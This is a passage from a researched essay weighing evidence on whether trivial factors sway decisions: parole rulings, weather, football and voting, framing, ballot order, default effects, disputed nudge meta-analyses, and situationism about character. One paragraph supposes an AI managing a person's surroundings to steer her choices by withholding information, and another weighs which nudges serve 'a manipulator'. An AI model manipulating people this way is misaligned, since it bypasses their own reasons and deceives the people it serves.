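Even if order matters, that doesn't show that food does. The depletion theory predicts that, if granting parole takes more mental effort than refusing it, a judge who has just granted several requests should be less likely to grant the next one than a judge who has refused the same number. *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion* (Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta, 2019) checked this prediction against the original data. The data strongly contradicted the theory under the assumption that all judges tire in the same way. When judges were allowed to differ, the theory clearly failed for only some of them, but it still had little support overall. Danziger's team had already noticed that judges who were generous earlier in the day tended to stay generous. A looser theory of fatigue might still explain the decline, but it would be harder to test.

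Evidence from other courts shows no consistent link between hunger and harsher rulings. In a large American city, judges released slightly fewer defendants at arraignment, the first court hearing after an arrest, in the hours before lunch and before dinner. But release rates did not recover after the meal, as they should have if hunger or fatigue had caused the drop. Among judges in Pakistan, each extra hour of fasting during Ramadan goes with an acquittal rate about 10% higher, the opposite of the hungry-judge effect. That result held when recalculated from the original data with different statistical controls. Ramadan also gives a devout judge religious reasons for mercy, so the effect may have nothing to do with hunger.

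The effect of order isn't constant either. Meier and colleagues mention research by Plonsky and others on asylum judges, who heard up to five cases a day and were harsher to the earlier applicants. A clerk who controlled the list of an Israeli parole board could apparently improve a prisoner's chances by about 14 points by moving him from eleventh place to first, but the same move might hurt an applicant in an asylum court. To use the effect, the clerk would need a good record of that particular court's past decisions and control over its schedule, which is much more power than control over what the judges eat.

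### Hot days, short nights and lost matches

Weather is a better natural experiment than the order of cases on a court's list, because nobody arranges it to suit particular cases. Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian examined 207,000 decisions by American immigration judges and reported in 2019 that a 10°F (about 5.6°C) rise in temperature reduced decisions in the applicant's favour by 6.55%. That reduction is relative to the usual grant rate. If a judge would otherwise grant one application in six, the heat lowers the rate by about 1 percentage point, and even at a grant rate of 50% it lowers it by only about 3 points.

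The legal scholar Holger Spamann could not reproduce Heyes and Saberian's result. He found errors in the data and the coding, and correcting them removed about two-thirds of the estimated effect. When he extended the sample from the original five years to 1990 through 2019, hot days were instead associated with slightly more favourable decisions. The larger sample also ruled out an effect of the size that Heyes and Saberian had reported.

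Spamann raised a different objection to a study of sleep. In 2017, Kyoungmin Cho and colleagues found that judges impose longer prison sentences just after the clocks go forward, when people lose an hour's sleep. But they counted only cases that ended in a prison sentence. According to Chatziathanasiou, the effect disappears once the measure of severity also includes defendants who did not go to prison.

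In 2018 Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan reported that judges gave young offenders harsher sentences after the local college football team unexpectedly lost. This claim is more specific than most because it concerns only unexpected losses, which one would expect to affect a fan's mood more than other losses. Chatziathanasiou nonetheless places it among findings that are less secure than the well-established influence of judges' political views.

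Researchers keep citing such results alongside one another long after they have been challenged. In 2025 Meier and colleagues still listed the temperature and sleep findings among the evidence that moods and tiredness affect judges, without discussing Spamann's criticisms. If each of these effects came from a search through large records for a surprising pattern, the number of effects mainly reflects how many people were searching, even though a reader who sees five or six in one paragraph may reasonably conclude that at least some must be true.

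### Football, sharks and elections

Voters might be easier to sway than judges, since most of them aren't trained to set irrelevant matters aside and don't have to justify their choice. In 2010 Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo reported that when a college football team won in the ten days before an election, the party in office gained 1.61 percentage points of the vote in the team's home county. Presumably the win put fans in a good mood and they gave the government some of the credit. A shift of 1.61 points from one party to the other changes the margin by about 3.2 points, which would be enough to decide a close race if it happened everywhere, but the reported effect was local.

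Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes re-examined the finding in 2015 by testing what else should be true if college football results affected votes. The effect should be larger where more people follow college football, but it was larger where fewer did. It should be concentrated in the team's home county, but it was just as strong in the rest of the state. Professional football is more popular, yet its results had no detectable effect on elections. Some counties voted on the same day for several offices held by different parties. Fans made happy by a win should favour the party in office in each contest, but Fowler and Montagnes did not find that pattern.

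Fowler and Montagnes concluded that the effect was probably a false positive, which they attributed to bad luck rather than a flawed design. When many teams test different irrelevant events, some will find an effect by chance, and publication bias favours those results. Malhotra, Mo and two colleagues published replications in 2022 that followed open science principles, and Fowler and Montagnes published a response the same year. The football effect therefore remains disputed. Even on the original estimate, it is a fortieth of the fall in favourable rulings that Danziger's team reported for judges.

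In July 1916 sharks killed four people in New Jersey, and tourists stayed away from the shore. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued in 2002 that voters punished President Woodrow Wilson for the attacks in that November's election, reducing his vote share in the beach counties by about 3 percentage points. In 2018 Fowler and Andrew Hall compared every recorded fatal shark attack in the United States with county results in presidential elections from 1872 to 2012, and found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect became smaller and less certain when they analysed the same election in other reasonable ways.

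Shark attacks are also less trivial than they first appear. A hotel owner who lost a summer's income to them might blame the government for failing to help. Unlike a football result, lost income is a reason a voter could give for opposing the president, whether or not the blame is fair.

*Here are just some of the factors that have been published*, a list on Andrew Gelman's blog, collects many similar claims and pairs a number of them with published criticisms. The factors include subliminal images, a chance encounter with a stranger, the sex of a hurricane's name and the last digit of a person's age. According to the list, many such large and consistent effects could hardly exist together.

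The more consistent findings about voters concern the ballot itself. Candidates gain from being listed first, and Meier and colleagues cite evidence from Ned Augenblick and Scott Nicholson that voters become more likely to choose the status quo as they work through a long ballot. This resembles the pattern among the Israeli judges. In both cases the influence comes from the task itself, whereas weather and football results are unrelated to the voter's task.

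### Effects that can occur and effects that do

In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments against the complaint that they don't resemble real life. He argued that researchers sometimes only want to know whether something can be made to happen. That is a legitimate question, but a positive answer doesn't show that the effect happens in ordinary life, where the conditions that produce it may be rare.

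In 2009 Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz asked students to rate how harmful ten invented food additives were, and the students rated the five with hard-to-pronounce names as more harmful. Štěpán Bahník and Marek Vranka got the same result in 2017 with the same ten names. But when they generated 50 new names by a standard procedure, how hard a name was to pronounce was unrelated to how dangerous the additive seemed. The original effect was reproducible, but it apparently depended on those particular names. The students also knew nothing about the additives except their names, and shoppers usually know more than that.

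Drug researchers expect this kind of disappointment. They screen thousands of molecules for an effect under controlled conditions, and more than 99% prove useless in a living body, which is more complicated. Psychologists have often tested effects only under controlled conditions, the equivalent of that first screening.

Court and election records show how people decide when they have case files, party loyalties and something at stake, but they leave the cause uncertain. The pattern in the parole data is real, but researchers still disagree about why it occurs. Routine medical records contain other patterns. Daljord and colleagues cite findings that patients with appointments later in the day are less likely to get screened for breast and colorectal cancer, and more likely to leave with a prescription for antibiotics or opioids. Doctors may be getting tired, or they may be running late, which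 gives them a reason to choose the quicker option.

An AI that managed a person's surroundings could in principle recreate the conditions under which an experiment found an effect, so even an uncommon effect might be useful to someone who wanted to steer a decision. But those conditions usually include a person who knows little about the options and loses nothing by choosing badly. To recreate them for a serious decision, the AI would have to withhold relevant information from her, which would change her choice far more than any trivial detail. It would also be a different kind of influence, because the information would have given her reasons to choose otherwise.

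## How much does the layout of a choice change what people choose?

Anyone who writes a form or a menu must decide how to word the options, how to order them and what happens if the reader does nothing. These details are part of the choice itself, so the reader can hardly avoid them, whereas she may never hear about a football result. The evidence that they affect decisions is much stronger than the evidence for priming, but researchers disagree about how large the effect is.

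### The same outcome in other words

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving everybody. The other group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die. The options are the same in both versions, since saving 200 means 400 die. Yet 72% of the first group took the certain option, compared with 22% of the second.

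The first Many Labs project repeated this experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. It found an effect of d = 0.60, about half the original 1.13 but still a gap of roughly 30 percentage points. The two priming effects the project tested did not replicate.

Psychologists once took both priming and framing effects as evidence that small details easily change people's judgments. Knobe argues that framing effects can be explained without that assumption. Given two wordings of the same problem, a person may believe that the safe option is right in the first, that the gamble is right in the second, and that the right answer can't depend on the wording. These beliefs contradict each other, but each can be stable. Knobe holds all three at once when he thinks about the problem, and compares them to a visual illusion that persists after the viewer knows it is one.

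Knobe's account is an interpretation of the results, not a test of them, but it would explain why framing replicates and priming doesn't. Priming was supposed to change what people think about a case, whereas on this account framing only determines which of their existing judgments the question brings up.

Framing, unlike porridge, is also useful for steering people because the direction of its effect is known in advance. Describing options in terms of lives saved tends to move people toward the safe one. But framing only moves people between options that already seem right to them under some description, and a person who hears both descriptions has to decide some other way.

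### First on the ballot

Some American states rotate the order of candidates between districts or draw it by lot, so researchers can measure the effect of position on real votes. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick studied Ohio, where the order rotates, and reported in 1998 that being listed first added about 2.5 percentage points to a candidate's vote on average. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai studied statewide elections from 1978 to 2002 in California, which orders names by a randomly drawn alphabet. They reported in 2008 that being listed first added about three points in nonpartisan races, and one to three points for major-party candidates in primaries. In general elections, where voters see a party label beside each name, they detected no gain for major-party candidates.

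Ballot order may be the best example of an incidental factor with leverage over decisions. The lottery for ballot positions rules out most other explanations, and the effect has appeared in more than one state. A three-point effect can decide a close race. But the effect disappears when the ballot gives voters even one familiar reason for choosing, so it probably influences mostly voters who have little other basis for choosing.

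### What people get by doing nothing

Drivers in Pennsylvania and New Jersey could once choose between car insurance with a full right to sue and a cheaper policy with a restricted right. The full right was the default in Pennsylvania, and 75% of drivers kept it. The restricted right was the default in New Jersey, and only 20% paid for the full right. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) recount the case in *Revisiting the status quo bias*. This was not a randomized experiment, so other differences between the states may explain part of the 55-point gap.

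Controlled experiments also show that the way a choice is presented can change what people choose. Xiao and colleagues repeated four classic hypothetical choices with two samples of just over 300 Americans. Participants were more likely to choose a budget, an investment or a job when the question described it as their current one, but there was no clear effect for the colour of a car. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on defaults that researchers ran on 11 groups. The default had a significant effect in 10 of them, with sizes from about d = 0.2 to 0.9.

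Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies in *When and why defaults influence decisions* and found an average effect of d = 0.68. Defaults had larger effects when people saw them as a recommendation from whoever had set them, or as the status quo.

Such figures usually describe outcomes at the moment of choice or soon after, and the later effect can be much smaller. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of people who count as organ donors is nearly 60 percentage points higher in countries that presume consent than in countries where people must sign up. But people in presumed-consent countries count as donors without having decided anything, and doctors often still consult the family. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, who made this comparison famous in 2003, estimated that presumed consent raised actual donations by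 only about 16%.

Automatic enrolment similarly brings many more employees into a pension plan at first. In 2024 James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues studied the later effects in nine American plans. Employees often changed jobs, and many withdrew their savings when they left. Many also opted out of automatic contribution increases. After accounting for all this, the team found that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by about 0.6% of income, and automatic increases added about 0.3%.

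A default can even backfire if people still have to do the hard part themselves. Szaszi and colleagues mention a study in which some patients were posted a prescheduled colonoscopy appointment. Their attendance was 22% lower than among patients who had to book for themselves, of whom 63% came. The default booked the appointment, but patients still had to turn up for an unpleasant procedure, and those who booked their own may have felt more committed to it.

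People can also offset a default elsewhere. A diner who accepts the vegetarian lunch may eat more meat at dinner, and a study that counts only lunches would miss it. Regression to the Meat, a blog, argues that nobody has produced a credible estimate of the net effect of plant-based defaults at scale. Defaults have the most lasting effect when nothing reopens the choice once it is made, as with an insurance policy that renews automatically.

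### One number for 447 results

Defaults and frames are two of many kinds of nudge. Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results from more than 200 publications to produce the average of d = 0.43 discussed earlier. In their corrected data, the average was 0.58 for changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults and the effort an option takes; 0.25 for changes to the information about it, such as labels or comparisons with neighbours; and 0.22 for help with following through, such as reminders.

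Mertens and colleagues found that small studies had reported larger effects, a common sign of publication bias. They calculated that the average effect could be as low as 0.08 if the bias was severe, but they doubted that it was and kept 0.43 as their main estimate. Their critics thought 0.43 was far too high and corrected it using several methods, all of which rely on assumptions about unpublished results.

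A selection model assumes that some kinds of result are less likely to be published. Suppose journals publish every significant positive result but only one in five of the others. The model then counts each of the others that was published as five results, which lowers the average effect. Nobody knows the true fraction, so the model estimates it by comparing the published results with the pattern expected if every result were published. Researchers usually assume that the true effects follow a bell curve.

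Other methods compare small studies with large ones. If studies with a standard error of 0.2 report an average effect of d = 0.45, and larger studies with a standard error of 0.1 report 0.25, a straight line through the two points reaches 0.05 at a standard error of zero, which represents an infinitely large study. The slope is about that steep in the data that Mertens and colleagues collected. This method treats the whole difference between small and large studies as bias, so it corrects too much if researchers use small samples for interventions that really are stronger, such as talking to people instead of sending a letter.

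Maier and colleagues averaged across many models of both kinds, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better, and estimated an average effect of 0.04. Some of these models assume that the average effect is exactly zero. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that the estimate can therefore shrink towards zero twice, once because of the starting assumption about likely effect sizes and again because of the weight given to models that assume zero effect.

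Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. A selection model gave −0.01. Keeping only studies large enough to detect a plausible effect gave 0.07. Trim and fill, which adds hypothetical studies to balance a lopsided set of results, gave 0.08.

| Evidence or method | Average d | What it takes for granted |
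|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.43 | Published results represent all results |
| Maier and colleagues' mix of models | 0.04 | The right correction is somewhere in the mix |
| Selection model | −0.01 | True effects follow a bell curve |
| Large enough studies only | 0.07 | Nudges in large studies are typical |
| Trim and fill | 0.08 | A complete set of results would be symmetrical |
| Preregistered studies only | 0.23 | Preregistered nudges are typical |

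The last figure comes from a separate meta-analysis cited in the 2025 review by Szaszi and colleagues. It was not corrected for publication bias, so it may still be somewhat high, but it is about ten times the average of 0.02 in preregistered priming studies. Despite its problems, research on nudges seems to have found some real effects, whereas research on priming may not have.

Maier and colleagues found that their data were about equally likely whether or not nudges as a whole had an average effect, so they did not show that nudges do nothing. They found evidence against an average effect for nudges that give information and for those that help people follow through. For changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the corrected average was 0.12, with a range from 0.00 to 0.43. It was 0.23 when they kept only the most precise result from each study. These estimates are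 too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

### Pasta, menus and bedtime reminders

Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, who write the blog Data Colada, thought that both sides were arguing about a meaningless number. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), they looked up the largest and smallest effects among the food studies. The largest came from a university cafeteria that secretly served 50% more pasta on some days, and customers ate more of it (d = 3.08). The smallest came from an online experiment that moved vegetarian dishes to their own section of a menu, after which fewer people chose them (d = −0.24). The average of these two effects is d = 1.42, which doesn't predict the effect of either serving more pasta or rearranging a menu.

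The minus sign is also questionable. The menu researchers had suspected that a separate section would put people off, and they were right. The meta-analysis counted the result as a failure because it defined success as more vegetarian meals.

The largest effect for reminders came from a subgroup in a study of 46 teenagers. Text messages about bedtime made no significant difference to how long the whole group slept, but the 20 white participants slept longer (d = 1.18). The meta-analysis included only the subgroup result. Mertens and colleagues had asked for the missing figures but got no reply.

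Simmons and colleagues found the corrected averages no more believable than the original. Maier and colleagues had estimated zero effect for financial nudges, with no evidence that the effect varied from one nudge to another. Taken literally, that would mean the insurance defaults in New Jersey and Pennsylvania made no difference.

Maier and his co-authors replied in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*. They accepted that researchers should not ordinarily pool such different interventions, but pointed out that they had only re-analysed what Mertens and colleagues had already pooled. With hindsight, they would have called their article "No Overall Evidence for Nudging". They also said that the pasta study did not involve a nudge, since diners cannot eat food they aren't served. Barbara Rolls, who helped run the study, agreed that it involved no nudge.

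But they defended averages as a guard against lucky results. A restaurant with two five-star ratings is probably not better than one with 200 ratings that average 4.7. They used the same reasoning to cut the estimate for the bedtime messages from d = 1.18 to 0.07, because other reminders had done little and this result came from a study of 20 teenagers.

We should discount a surprising result from a small sample, and the average of similar studies is a sensible guide to how much. People eat more when they have more on the plate for reasons unrelated to reminders, so the failure of text-message reminders is a weaker reason to discount the pasta result.

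### Failures that nobody has seen

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* raises a different objection to the corrections. About 91% of the published estimates are positive. Maier and colleagues' model gives an average true effect of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.32. If true effects follow a bell curve with those values, about 45% of nudges would push people the wrong way. Few such results are in print, so the model fits only if most of them went unpublished.

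Many failures may be missing from the published results. But those results would look much the same if few were missing and the true effects were lopsided instead of following a bell curve, with most nudges having tiny positive effects, a few having large ones and hardly any backfiring. We can't tell from the published results which account is right. Replication Index's *Why Most Meta-Analyses (in Psychology) Could Be False* (2026) finds the same difficulty in another meta-analysis, where the estimated range of true effects ran from −1.05 to 1.77 even though no published study had reported a large effect in the wrong direction.

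Replication Index then averaged only the true effects estimated to be above zero under each model. The average was d = 0.26 under Maier and colleagues' model and 0.44 under the selection model. The blog interprets this as a sign that successful nudges keep most of their strength after correction.

Those figures are less encouraging than they look. Even if a set of interventions did as much harm as good, with effects following a bell curve centred on zero, the positive half would average about 0.8 of the standard deviation of the effects. The average for the positive half is useful only to someone who can tell beforehand which interventions will succeed.

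Replication Index also tried a method that doesn't assume a bell curve. It takes only the positive results and uses the strength of the significant ones to estimate how many others are missing. The average effect for all positive results was d = 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60, and about 72% of the significant ones should succeed again in an exact repeat. This is good evidence that some nudges work, but because the method leaves out negative results, it can't show how often a new nudge would fail or backfire.

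The blog is not quite fair in criticising both sets of critics for leaving out how widely the effects vary, because Szaszi and colleagues noted that if bias was severe, 95% of true effects would lie within 1.00 of an average of 0.08. Their later review compares this to a sleeping pill that adds 8 minutes of sleep a night on average but might add 108 or take away 92. They also warned that publication bias may itself have caused some of this variation, if it inflated some results more than others.

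Some of the reported effect comes from how researchers measure the outcome. Customers who finished their pasta all got the same maximum score, so the scores varied little, and dividing by that small variation produced an effect size (d) of 3.08 for larger portions. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

### The same dispute about the climate

In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) used a version of Maier and colleagues' method to re-analyse 144 results from 91 field studies. The studies tested ways to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour without offering money, such as asking people to recycle or to reuse hotel towels. The average improvement was d = 0.093 before correction. After correction it was 0.000, and the data were about 64 times more likely if the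 average effect was zero than if it was not. The remaining variation between studies was small, with a standard deviation of 0.04.

This analysis gave almost all its weight to one model, which fits a straight line to the effects from small studies to large ones. When Hardaker and colleagues left out such models and used only selection models, the average was 0.064 and the evidence no longer favoured either side. For recycling and for programmes that engaged people actively, the selection models supported a sizeable effect. The strong conclusion therefore depends on whether small studies found larger effects because of bias or because they tested more intensive programmes.

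The 11 results that the original data set labelled as nudges showed larger effects than most, with a corrected average of 0.169, though the range ran from zero to 0.452. Appeals averaged 0.019, comparisons with other people 0.008 and information 0.001. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* found a similar pattern in health. Across 89 studies, messages about what other people do had a small effect, but it vanished after correction.

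Broader reviews also find that most of the average effect disappears after correction. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and training, and correction reduced the average from 0.173 to 0.063. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes another synthesis, of 14 meta-analyses of nudges, in which the average fell from 0.27 to 0.004 after a correction for small studies. That correction may go too far, as its authors acknowledge. The reviews cover some of the same studies, so they are not independent confirmations.

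### Trials with nothing missing

The surest way to deal with unpublished results is to obtain them, as DellaVigna and Linos (2022) did for two American nudge units in *RCTs to Scale*. Those results gave the average of 1.4 percentage points mentioned earlier, compared with 8.7 in academic journals. A typical trial tested whether a clearer letter, a reminder or a comparison with other people would get more residents to, for example, claim a benefit or repair their homes.

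In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), the median nudge in the journals reached 484 people, and the median nudge from the units reached 10,006. A trial with 484 people has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 6.3 points or more, while a trial with 10,006 can detect one of 0.8 points. A small trial of a typical nudge will therefore usually need luck to reach statistical significance.

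The published trials seem to include many that got strong results partly by luck. A paper's best result fell just above the usual threshold for significance more than four times as often as just below it. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no significant result had only about a 10% chance of being published. In the final version of their paper, they attribute about 70% of the gap between the published trials (8.7 points) and the nudge units' trials (1.4 points) to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. Academic researchers more often dealt with people in person or redesigned the choice, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails.

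The journals' average may also have been unreliable because it depended heavily on one study. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022) point out in *Meaningless Means #2* that removing that study, which was about bananas, lowers the average from 8.7 to 6.4 points.

Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a rise of 1.4 points from the units' baseline of 17.2% corresponds to d = 0.05. The units' figure needed no correction, yet it is close to the corrected averages for the published literature. This supports the critics of the 0.43 average, at least for nudges that make a few changes to a letter.

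The estimate of 1.4 percentage points is weak evidence about defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos left out the one trial that changed them, and institutional constraints largely kept the units from making such changes. Partly for that reason, they regard the estimate as a lower bound on what behavioural science can do. But it is a fair estimate of what someone can achieve by changing the words on a page. If 1,000 people received the improved letter, about 14 would act who otherwise would not have.

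Experts overestimated the units' average effect. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict it, the median guess was 4 points. People who ran nudges professionally guessed 1.95 points, perhaps because they had also seen the trials that failed.

Letters can keep influencing people for a while if they are sent regularly. Mertens and colleagues describe a trial with more than 600,000 American households, in which regular reports comparing a home's energy use with its neighbours' reduced consumption by 2%. That saving is worthwhile across a whole country, but too small to notice in a single home. When such reports stop, the effect fades by 10 to 20% a year, according to *Emotion Beyond Bias*.

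### The best nudge and the average one

Somebody who wants a particular result can look for a nudge that is stronger than average. Suppose that true effects follow the bell curve that Maier and colleagues estimated, with an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.32. The best of ten random nudges would then have an expected effect of about 0.53, enough to move 20 people in 100 above the midpoint. With the much narrower spread around zero that Hardaker and colleagues found, the best of ten would have an expected effect of only about 0.06. So whether the average is 0.04 or 0.43 matters less to a manipulator than how much true effects vary and whether anybody can identify the best nudge in advance.

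Trying all ten and keeping the one that appears to work best is unreliable if the trials are small. The bedtime messages, for example, appeared very effective, at d = 1.18. Government units could choose more safely because they often tested several versions of a letter on thousands of people each and could adopt the one that did best.

*Scaling Nudges* (2025), which draws on 123 randomised trials, examines how the effects of nudges vary with how motivated people already were and whether they merely substituted one behaviour for another. Both factors would limit a manipulator, since a nudge adds little control over people's final behaviour if it works only on those already inclined to act, or if they offset it elsewhere.

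The interventions with large and believable effects make an option easier to take. Defaults spare people the effort of choosing, and larger portions put more food in front of them. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports that, in studies of healthy eating, making healthy food easier to reach worked better than nutrition labels or attractive graphics. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites evidence that people respond to a nudge about as much when they are told about it.

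Most of these factors give people a reason for their choice, even if a weak one. A person might well say that she ate more because there was more to eat. Wording and ballot order are harder to defend as reasons, yet they have reliable effects. Ballot order matters least when voters have other information. Whoever controls the layout of a choice would influence people more by making an option easier to choose than by making it sound better or putting it first.

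## Do situations matter more than character?

Some philosophers, citing experiments on small changes of circumstance, argue that if such changes can alter how people treat one another, most people lack the steady traits that words such as "honest" and "compassionate" imply. This view, situationism, holds that differences between situations, including trivial ones, explain behaviour better than character does. If it is right, whoever controls a person's surroundings could influence her moral conduct as well as everyday choices such as what to eat.

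### The case against character

In the tradition that goes back to Aristotle, a compassionate person has suitable thoughts and feelings, acts on them, and does so in all sorts of situations. She doesn't help only when she is alone, or only when the person in trouble is pleasant. Upton (2009), in *Virtue Ethics and Moral Psychology*, describes how Doris and another philosopher, Gilbert Harman, attacked the requirement of consistency. Their arguments differ in detail but share two premises:

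1. If most people had robust traits, small and morally irrelevant changes of situation would rarely alter whether they behaved well.
2. Such changes often do alter it.

It follows that most people don't have robust traits.

Harman went furthest, writing in 1999 that "there is no empirical basis for the existence of character traits". He recommended that people who want to behave better change their circumstances instead of trying to cultivate virtue. Doris takes a milder view in *Lack of Character* (2002). Although he writes that, "to put things crudely, people typically lack character", he thinks robust traits are rare and accepts local ones, such as being honest at work but not at home, which can still guide a person's choices. In one of his examples, someone who knows that she is loyal to her husband only when sober turns down dinner and drinks with a colleague who is attracted to her.

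On Kwame Anthony Appiah's reading, situationists claim that people overestimate disposition and underestimate situation when they explain behaviour. Critics sometimes treat situationists as denying that traits exist at all, but a review of Appiah's *Experiments in Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls that a distortion.

The important premise for leverage is that morally irrelevant changes alter moral conduct. Whether the evidence supports that premise depends on what the experimenters changed.

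### A dime and the smell of baking

In 1972 Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones. As each caller left the booth, a woman dropped a folder of papers nearby. Fourteen of the 16 callers who had found a dime helped her pick the papers up, compared with one of the 25 who had not.

A found dime is an incidental factor. It may put a person in a good mood, but nobody would give the extra ten cents as a reason for helping a stranger. Yet the dime seems to have had a very large effect. The share of people who helped rose from 4% to 87%, which corresponds to about d = 2.9 on the bell-curve conversion used earlier. That is about 1.5 times the fall in favourable parole rulings, which critics considered too large to be caused by hunger.

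In 1975, *The Facilitation of Anonymous Helpfulness by a Fortuitous Pleasant Event* cited the finding in a discussion of simple ways to make people more helpful. But Blevins and Murphy had already repeated the telephone-booth experiment in 1974 and found no effect. In *Dimes and Helping*, Weyant and Clark (1976) then repeated a later experiment from *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*. It measured whether people would post a letter that somebody seemed to have lost. Those who found a dime posted it no more often than those who didn't.

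Posting a letter is a different kind of help from picking up papers, and these repeats were also small, so they don't prove that the dime had no effect. Still, a result from 41 people that other researchers could not reproduce is weak evidence for a general theory of human character.

Pleasant smells are the other well-known incidental factor in this debate. Robert Baron reported in 1997 that people in a shopping mall were more willing to give a stranger change for a dollar near places that smelled of baking or coffee. A shopper would be unlikely to mention the smell as her reason. But the smells came from the shops, so people near them may have differed from other shoppers. Someone who has just bought a coffee may be in less of a hurry and is more likely to have change.

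Upton lists further influences on helping, including sunshine, mild temperatures, light winds and the absence of loud, grating noise. Some of these are less trivial than they look, because a person who stops to help in a cold wind or beside a noisy machine has to put up with it for longer. Upton also lists growing up outside a city, which is a fact about the person's past, not the situation.

### Hurry, bystanders and orders

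In the best-known study of helping in this debate, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary, one at a time, to give a short talk in another building in 1973. On the way, each student passed a man who seemed to be in distress. Among students who had been told that they had plenty of time, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who were on time and 10% of those who were late.

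The groups were small, with the two extreme percentages corresponding to about five students out of eight and one out of ten, so the true effect of hurry could be much smaller than 53 percentage points. Hurry also gave students a reason not to stop, since a student who walked on could say that people were waiting for him. Some of the students were going to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger. That is a far stronger reminder to help than a word hidden in a language exercise, but it made no statistically significant difference. A study of 40 people could easily have missed a moderate effect.

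Other people's behaviour is also more than a trivial detail. A review of *Lack of Character* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes an experiment in which people encountered what might be an emergency. When two people working for the experimenter were present and did nothing, the share who responded fell from 70% to 7%. Calm bystanders are some evidence that nothing is wrong, and anyone who rushes to help in front of them risks looking foolish.

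Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments put much more pressure on people. Milgram recruited volunteers through a newspaper advertisement and told them to give another participant an electric shock for each mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the other participant was an actor. The shock levels rose in 30 steps to 450 volts. Whenever a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter urged them on with a series of set phrases, the last of which was "You have no other choice, you must go on." After the 330-volt shock, the actor screamed and then pretended to be unconscious. About two-thirds of the volunteers still gave him the eight remaining shocks.

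Obeying a scientist was a bad reason to continue, but it was a reason, and a volunteer could have cited it in his defence. Sorted by what the experimenters changed, the studies look like this:

| Study | What changed | Result | Kind of factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isen and Levin | A dime in the coin return | 87% helped with it, 4% without | Incidental |
| Baron | The smell of baking or coffee | More people gave change | Incidental |
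| Darley and Batson | How late the students were | 63%, 45% and 10% helped | Reason-giving |
| Bystander experiment | Two people who did nothing | Response fell from 70% to 7% | Reason-giving |
| Milgram | An authority's repeated orders | About two-thirds gave every shock | Reason-giving |

Doris opens his case by grouping hurry, found change and Milgram's orders together as evidence that behaviour is "extraordinarily sensitive to variation in circumstance". The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Doris doesn't separate the morally relevant features of situations from the trivial ones. The reviewer's example is the share of people who sheltered Jews during the Second World War, which differed greatly between occupied countries. Doris counts this in favour of situationism, but the penalty for helping was death in Poland and not in Denmark or France. Someone who would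 take a moderate risk for a stranger but wouldn't risk death isn't being swayed by a trivial detail. The reviewer also cites research by Samuel and Pearl Oliner, who found a few stable personality types among those who rescued Jews on their own initiative.

The distinction matters more to the question of leverage than to Doris's conclusion about virtue. A person who harms a stranger because a scientist tells her to is not robustly compassionate, even if her motive is understandable. But her behaviour does not show that a smell or a coin could have had the same effect.

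### What one afternoon can show about a person

Many defenders of virtue reply that Harman and Doris attacked a caricature that reduces a virtue to a habit of outward behaviour. Sreenivasan (2002) develops this reply in detail in *Errors about errors*. He accepts the experimental results for the sake of argument but disputes whether they test traits.

He gives three reasons. The experimenters ignored how each participant understood the situation, so a seminarian who thought the man was merely drunk and sleeping it off would count as lacking compassion. Some of the behaviour they measured is only marginally relevant to the trait. And virtue means responding as one should, which isn't always the response the experimenters were counting. A student who hurries past, for example, may be keeping a promise to the people waiting for him.

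These objections apply to some studies more than others. Few people would judge someone's compassion by whether she picks up a stranger's papers. Milgram's experiment is harder to dismiss as trivial, because the volunteers could hear the man scream. Some may have doubted that the shocks were real, and most presumably assumed that a scientist would not let anyone be seriously harmed. Either belief would make their behaviour less cruel, but still not admirable.

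Drawing conclusions about character from these experiments is also problematic because a trait is supposed to show in one person's behaviour over many occasions, and Darley and Batson saw each student only once. Their percentages compare different people in different situations. Imagine 100 seminarians whose ranking by compassion is the same in every situation. When they have plenty of time, the 63 most compassionate stop. When they are late, only the top 10 do. Hurry then changes what 53 students do, even though character alone determines which students stop in each situation.

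Darley and Batson measured the students' religious outlook, which didn't predict who would stop, but they didn't measure compassion itself. Their results are therefore consistent with character mattering a great deal or hardly at all. Doris could reply that only 10 of the 100 imaginary students help in both situations, which is what he means by calling robust traits rare. Both sides can be right, because Doris is asking how many people meet a demanding standard, while his critics are asking whether people differ in lasting ways.

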